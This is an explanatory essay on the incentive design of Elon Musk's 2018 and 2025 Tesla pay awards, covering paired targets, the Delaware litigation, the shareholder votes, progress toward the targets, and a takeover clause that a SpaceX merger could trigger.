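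Pairing the targets also gives better evidence of effort. Suppose an executive has a 0.5 chance of meeting each target by working hard and a 0.3 chance otherwise, and that luck on one target is unrelated to luck on the other. The executive will work hard only if doing so raises average pay by at least 1. In the measure that Hoffmann and colleagues use for the loan officer, meeting one target has L = 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4, so the package must be worth at least 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 on average. Meeting both has L = 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, which lowers the required average value to 1.56. The gain is smaller if the same luck affects both targets, as it partly does here because higher profits usually raise the share price.

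Now suppose the executive can skip the work and instead talk up the share price, which takes no effort and raises the chance of meeting the market-value target to 0.6. If that is the only target, no bonus can make work the better choice, because talk succeeds more often. With both targets, talk succeeds 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time and work succeeds 25% of the time. A bonus of 14.29 is then enough to make work worthwhile, though it is still expensive, at 3.57 on average.

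Tesla's market value and operating results diverged widely under the 2018 award. Its market value passed $650 billion around the end of 2020, but its operating results did not meet the matching target until early 2023. By the start of that year, the company was worth less than $400 billion. Musk still earned the last tranche because he did not have to meet both targets at the same time. Investor optimism that lasts long enough can therefore satisfy a market value target permanently, even if the value later falls.

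The 2025 agreement partly guards against brief rises in Tesla's market value by requiring the average to reach the target over both the previous six months and the previous thirty days. Five months at $1.8 trillion and one at $2.6 trillion would average $1.93 trillion, which is not enough for the first tranche. Large acquisitions raise the remaining market-value targets by the price paid, so Musk cannot meet them by having Tesla buy other companies.

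The operating targets are looser. Musk can choose whichever prove easiest, and their definitions are broad. A "bot" is any mobile product that uses artificial intelligence, other than a vehicle. One car can count toward three targets, as a delivery, a software subscription and a driverless taxi. The profit targets use adjusted EBITDA, which excludes the cost of paying staff in shares, so the award itself, which Tesla's accounts value at more than $150 billion, doesn't reduce the profit counted toward them.

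Another clause lets Musk earn tranches on market value alone from September 2028, with no operating targets. It applies if something outside Tesla's control substantially hinders one of the three newer product targets, and if Tesla's average market value over a full year also reaches the required level. The agreement's examples include wars, pandemics and laws that restrict driverless cars. Excusing an executive for a war is reasonable, but persuading regulators to accept driverless taxis is a large part of launching them, so excusing him for restrictive laws weakens his incentive to do that part well.

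### What research has found about targets

The share of large American companies giving top executives awards of this kind, which vest on performance, rose from 20% in 1998 to 70% in 2012, according to *Performance-Vesting Provisions in Executive Compensation* by Bettis, Bizjak and colleagues (2018). An earlier study by the same group, *Stock and Option Grants with Performance-based Vesting Provisions* (2010), found that companies using such awards later had better operating results than similar companies without them. This doesn't show that the targets caused the better results, since a board may be more willing to set targets when it expects the company to do well. New chief executives were also more likely to get these awards, and a change of leadership can improve results by itself.

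The evidence that executives manage results to hit their targets is stronger. Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017), in *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance*, compared companies that narrowly beat the goals in their executives' contracts with those that narrowly missed. If nobody managed the results, the two groups should be about the same size, but far more companies narrowly beat their goals. Those that just beat a goal for earnings per share had unusually high accruals and spent less on research. The imbalance was greatest for earnings goals and when pay depended on a single goal, which supports Tesla's use of paired goals.

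*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that growth in research and capital spending slowed in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares were due to vest. Boards had set those dates years earlier, so a temporary lack of good projects is unlikely to explain the pattern. All the shares Musk earns in the first five years vest on a single day. The limit on sales reduces the temptation to cut investment before then, since he could not sell tranches earned after March 2028 on that day.

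These studies mostly examine accounting goals and ordinary vesting, so they provide less evidence about market-value targets on Tesla's scale. An executive cannot directly raise a share price with an accounting entry, but can influence it with forecasts and product announcements. Averaging market value over six months makes this harder but does not prevent it, particularly at a company whose value depends heavily on products it has yet to sell in large numbers.

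### What Musk's own shares already provided

Musk owned about 22% of Tesla when the board made the 2018 award, so each $50 billion increase in the company's value made him about $11 billion richer even without the award. This gave him a stronger financial incentive to do his job well than almost any other executive has.

His stake was smaller in 2025 but still very large. PortfolioSavvy's *Form 4 Insider Report for Tesla, Inc* (2025), a copy of Musk's filing, lists 413 million shares he already held through a trust. If Tesla reached a market value of $8.5 trillion, those shares would gain roughly $860 billion, about as much as the entire new award. The 2018 options, then still in dispute, would gain another $630 billion.

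Part of the new award pays for work that Musk would do anyway. Suppose his existing shares and options give him 20% of any increase in Tesla's value, and the new award would raise that to 29%. A project would add $10 billion to Tesla's value but take up time that Musk could use to make $2.5 billion elsewhere. With 20% he would get $2 billion and turn the project down, and with 29% he would get $2.9 billion and take it on. If the project cost him only $1 billion, he would take it on in either case, and the extra $0.9 billion would be a rent. The award changes his decision only on projects whose cost to him is between 20% and 29% of the gain.

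Musk's outside option is unusual because he runs several companies. The alternative to working harder at Tesla is usually working harder at another business he partly owns. The largest is SpaceX, which makes rockets and listed its shares in 2026. Kirkham reports a Barclays estimate that Musk would own about 37% of SpaceX and Tesla combined. He would own less than 37% of Tesla even after meeting every target, so his share of SpaceX must be above 37%. An extra $10 billion of value at SpaceX would therefore earn him at least $3.7 billion. Even with the full award, he would gain less from an hour spent at Tesla than from one spent at SpaceX.

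This is the best economic argument for the award, although it would be stronger if the award required those hours. To qualify, Musk need only be chief executive or an executive in charge of products or operations, and the agreement sets no minimum amount of time.

Leaving would also be expensive for Musk even without an award. If his departure cut the share price by a third from its level at the grant, the shares in his trust would lose about $46 billion in value. His stake therefore already gave him much of the incentive he needed to stay, and a smaller award might have been enough to provide the rest.

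### A court cancels the 2018 award, and another restores it

Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over the 2018 award within months. On 30 January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the whole package, worth up to $55.8 billion. She found that Musk had effectively controlled Tesla's side of the negotiation through his ties to the directors, and that Tesla had misinformed shareholders before they approved the award. She also criticised the board for never asking whether Tesla needed the award to keep Musk and reach its goals, which in mechanism design terms means the directors had not tried to find out how much of the award was rent.

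Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve the award again. According to Tesla's *Commitments and Contingencies*, 72% of the votes not belonging to Musk or his brother Kimbal were in favour. In December 2024, McCormick refused to change her ruling and awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million.

In August 2025, while the appeal was pending, the board granted Musk an interim award of 96 million shares as a substitute for the 2018 options. He would pay $23.34 per share, the same price as under those options. Tesla's filing made the award contingent on the court ruling, so that Musk would not collect both if the courts let him exercise the old options in full.

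On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). The court ruled only on the remedy, rescission, and did not settle whether the board had treated shareholders unfairly. Rescission undoes a contract by putting both sides back where they were before it. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Tesla CEO Compensation Plan* (2025) explains that Musk had already worked for six years and met the targets for every tranche, so taking back the options would not have returned him to his earlier position.

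McCormick had reasoned that Musk was not left unpaid, because the shares he already owned had grown greatly in value. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because he had owned those shares before the award and Tesla had not promised him their growth as pay for the work. An economist might side with McCormick on whether the award was necessary, but the court was deciding a separate question, whether Musk should be paid after meeting its terms.

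In principle, a court could have let Musk keep a fair reward and ordered him to give up the excess. McCormick had expected the defendants to propose this, relying on earlier cases about disgorgement, in which a court makes someone hand over an unjust gain. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that those cases did not fit, because disgorgement doesn't require the court to put both sides back where they started. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* adds that Tornetta had to propose and support any alternative himself. He had asked only for full cancellation, so the Delaware Supreme Court awarded $1 in damages. It replaced his lawyers' fee with four times the normal charge for their hours, plus expenses.

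The excess, which is Musk's rent, would have been difficult to calculate because no one can observe what he would have done for fewer options. The options were worth about $94 billion at the share price of September 2025, so if half as many would have had the same effect, the excess was about $47 billion.

Under the ruling, performance pay is easiest to cancel before the executive has done anything in return. But lawsuits take years, and Tornetta's did not reach trial until late 2022, when Musk had earned almost all of the tranches. Deferring the pay doesn't solve this problem. Musk had not exercised the options, so Tesla had not yet handed over the shares, but the cancellation still failed because he had finished the work. A clawback clause avoids the problem because both sides agree in advance on when the pay must be returned.

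The decision protects executives from companies that try to cancel an award after seeing the results. If companies could cancel awards once the work was done, executives would have less reason to accept them. But the decision also weakens the deterrent against excessive awards. A conflicted board that grants too much can expect the award to survive unless a shareholder sues quickly or can show what a fair award would have been.

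### The board's case for 2025 and the critics' case

Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and its board asked shareholders to approve the new award in November 2025. In Tesla's (2025) material for shareholders, the director Kathleen Wilson-Thompson said that the award would "retain and incentivize" Musk. The award's structure supports part of this claim, since Musk gets nothing from it unless Tesla's value reaches $2 trillion, about 80% above its value at the grant. If Tesla met every target, someone who held $1,000 of shares at the grant would have about $7,200.

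The award also affects control of Tesla. In October 2025, Musk told investors that he was uneasy about building a large number of robots without more votes, asking "can I just be ousted at some point in the future?" He can vote the shares as soon as he earns them, so the award compensates him partly with voting power. Kirkham reports that meeting every target would give Musk about 29% of the votes. That would make it harder for other shareholders to remove him, a disadvantage to them that no estimate of the award's dollar value includes.

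Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, opposed the award as "excessively dilutive", meaning that the new shares would reduce existing owners' stakes too much. SOC Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) urged shareholders to reject both the award and the three directors up for election, and criticized the company's erratic performance. Supporters can reply that dilution is small beside a nearly eightfold gain, but this justifies the award only if the award causes the gain, and Musk's large existing stake gives reason to doubt that it does.

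About 77% of the votes cast for or against the award were in favour. If Musk voted the 413 million shares in his trust for it, about 72% of the other votes were in favour.

### Where the targets stand

Musk had met none of the 2025 award's targets by early November 2026. Tesla's accounts put his 2025 pay at $158.36 billion, but he received nothing, as IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026) explains. The figure is an estimate of what the award may be worth. Shareholders approved that year's executive pay in an advisory vote on 3 December.

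Tesla's market value was $1.68 trillion at that time, according to 胡 (2026), *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*, a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting. The value would have to rise 19% and average that level for six months to reach the first target.

Tesla could meet one operating target, 20 million vehicles delivered, without growing. It reported in a quarterly update that it had delivered 9.7 million vehicles in total by the middle of 2026, up from 8.0 million a year earlier. At that rate it would reach 20 million around the middle of 2032, three years before the award expires. For the first tranche, then, requiring an operating target may add little to the market-value target. Subscriptions to the driving software stood at 1.48 million, against a target of 10 million. They had grown 56% in a year, and four more years of similar growth would bring them close to the target. The profit targets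 look much harder, since adjusted EBITDA was roughly $16 billion in 2024 and the lowest target is $50 billion.

### The takeover clause

The Irish Times' *Musk's trillion-dollar pay deal has a convenient escape clause* (2026) pointed out that a takeover of Tesla, even by an affiliated company, could trigger a large payout to Musk without the operating targets being met. The award agreement confirms that if control of Tesla changes, the board must disregard those targets and consider only market value, using the last closing price or the deal price, whichever is higher, with no averaging. Shares released this way vest immediately, and Musk forfeits every tranche that the price does not release.

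SpaceX would count as a buyer. A change of control occurs when one person or group acquires more than half of Tesla's votes, and the definition has no exception for companies that Musk runs. It does exempt deals that leave Tesla's shareholders with at least half the votes in the combined company. At the values reported in early December, $1.88 trillion for SpaceX and $1.68 trillion for Tesla, an exchange of shares would leave Tesla's shareholders with about 47% of the combined company and an even smaller share of its votes, because many of Musk's SpaceX shares carry ten votes each.

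| Value of Tesla in the deal | Increase over $1.68 trillion | Tranches released | Worth to Musk after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9 trillion | 13% | 0 | Nothing |
| $2 trillion | 19% | 1 | $8 billion |
| $2.5 trillion | 49% | 2 | $26 billion |
| $3 trillion | 79% | 3 | $55 billion |

After a takeover, Tesla would have no share price of its own, and the buyer could make the executive miss the remaining targets, as Johnson & Johnson did with iPlatform. Clauses like this protect the executive by settling the award at the deal price, but that protection makes little sense when the executive controls the buyer.

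Even so, the clause is unlikely to pay Musk anything near $1 trillion. The pay experts Kirkham consulted thought a price far above the market was unlikely. Musk would also pay part of any premium himself, because he owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla. He would be most tempted to raise the price just below a step in the table, where a slightly higher price releases a whole tranche. Raising the deal value from just under $2 trillion to $2 trillion would be worth $8 billion to him.

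A merger could give Musk more voting power, which he seems to want more than the shares themselves. Barclays estimates that he would have 56% of the votes in the combined company, almost twice what he could get by meeting all of Tesla's targets. SpaceX has already given him the votes attached to its own performance award, although he gets no money from those shares unless he meets targets that include a colony of a million people on Mars. The prospect of more votes was a reason for him to meet Tesla's targets, and a merger would remove both that reason and the targets.

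The agreement leaves decisions about the award to Tesla directors with no personal interest in them, but those directors are also in a difficult position. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs Tesla's executive pay committee, joined SpaceX's board in February 2026, according to Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (2026). Both companies have since formed special committees to consider a merger. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, told the December meeting that the committees had made progress but had no agreement. Any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).
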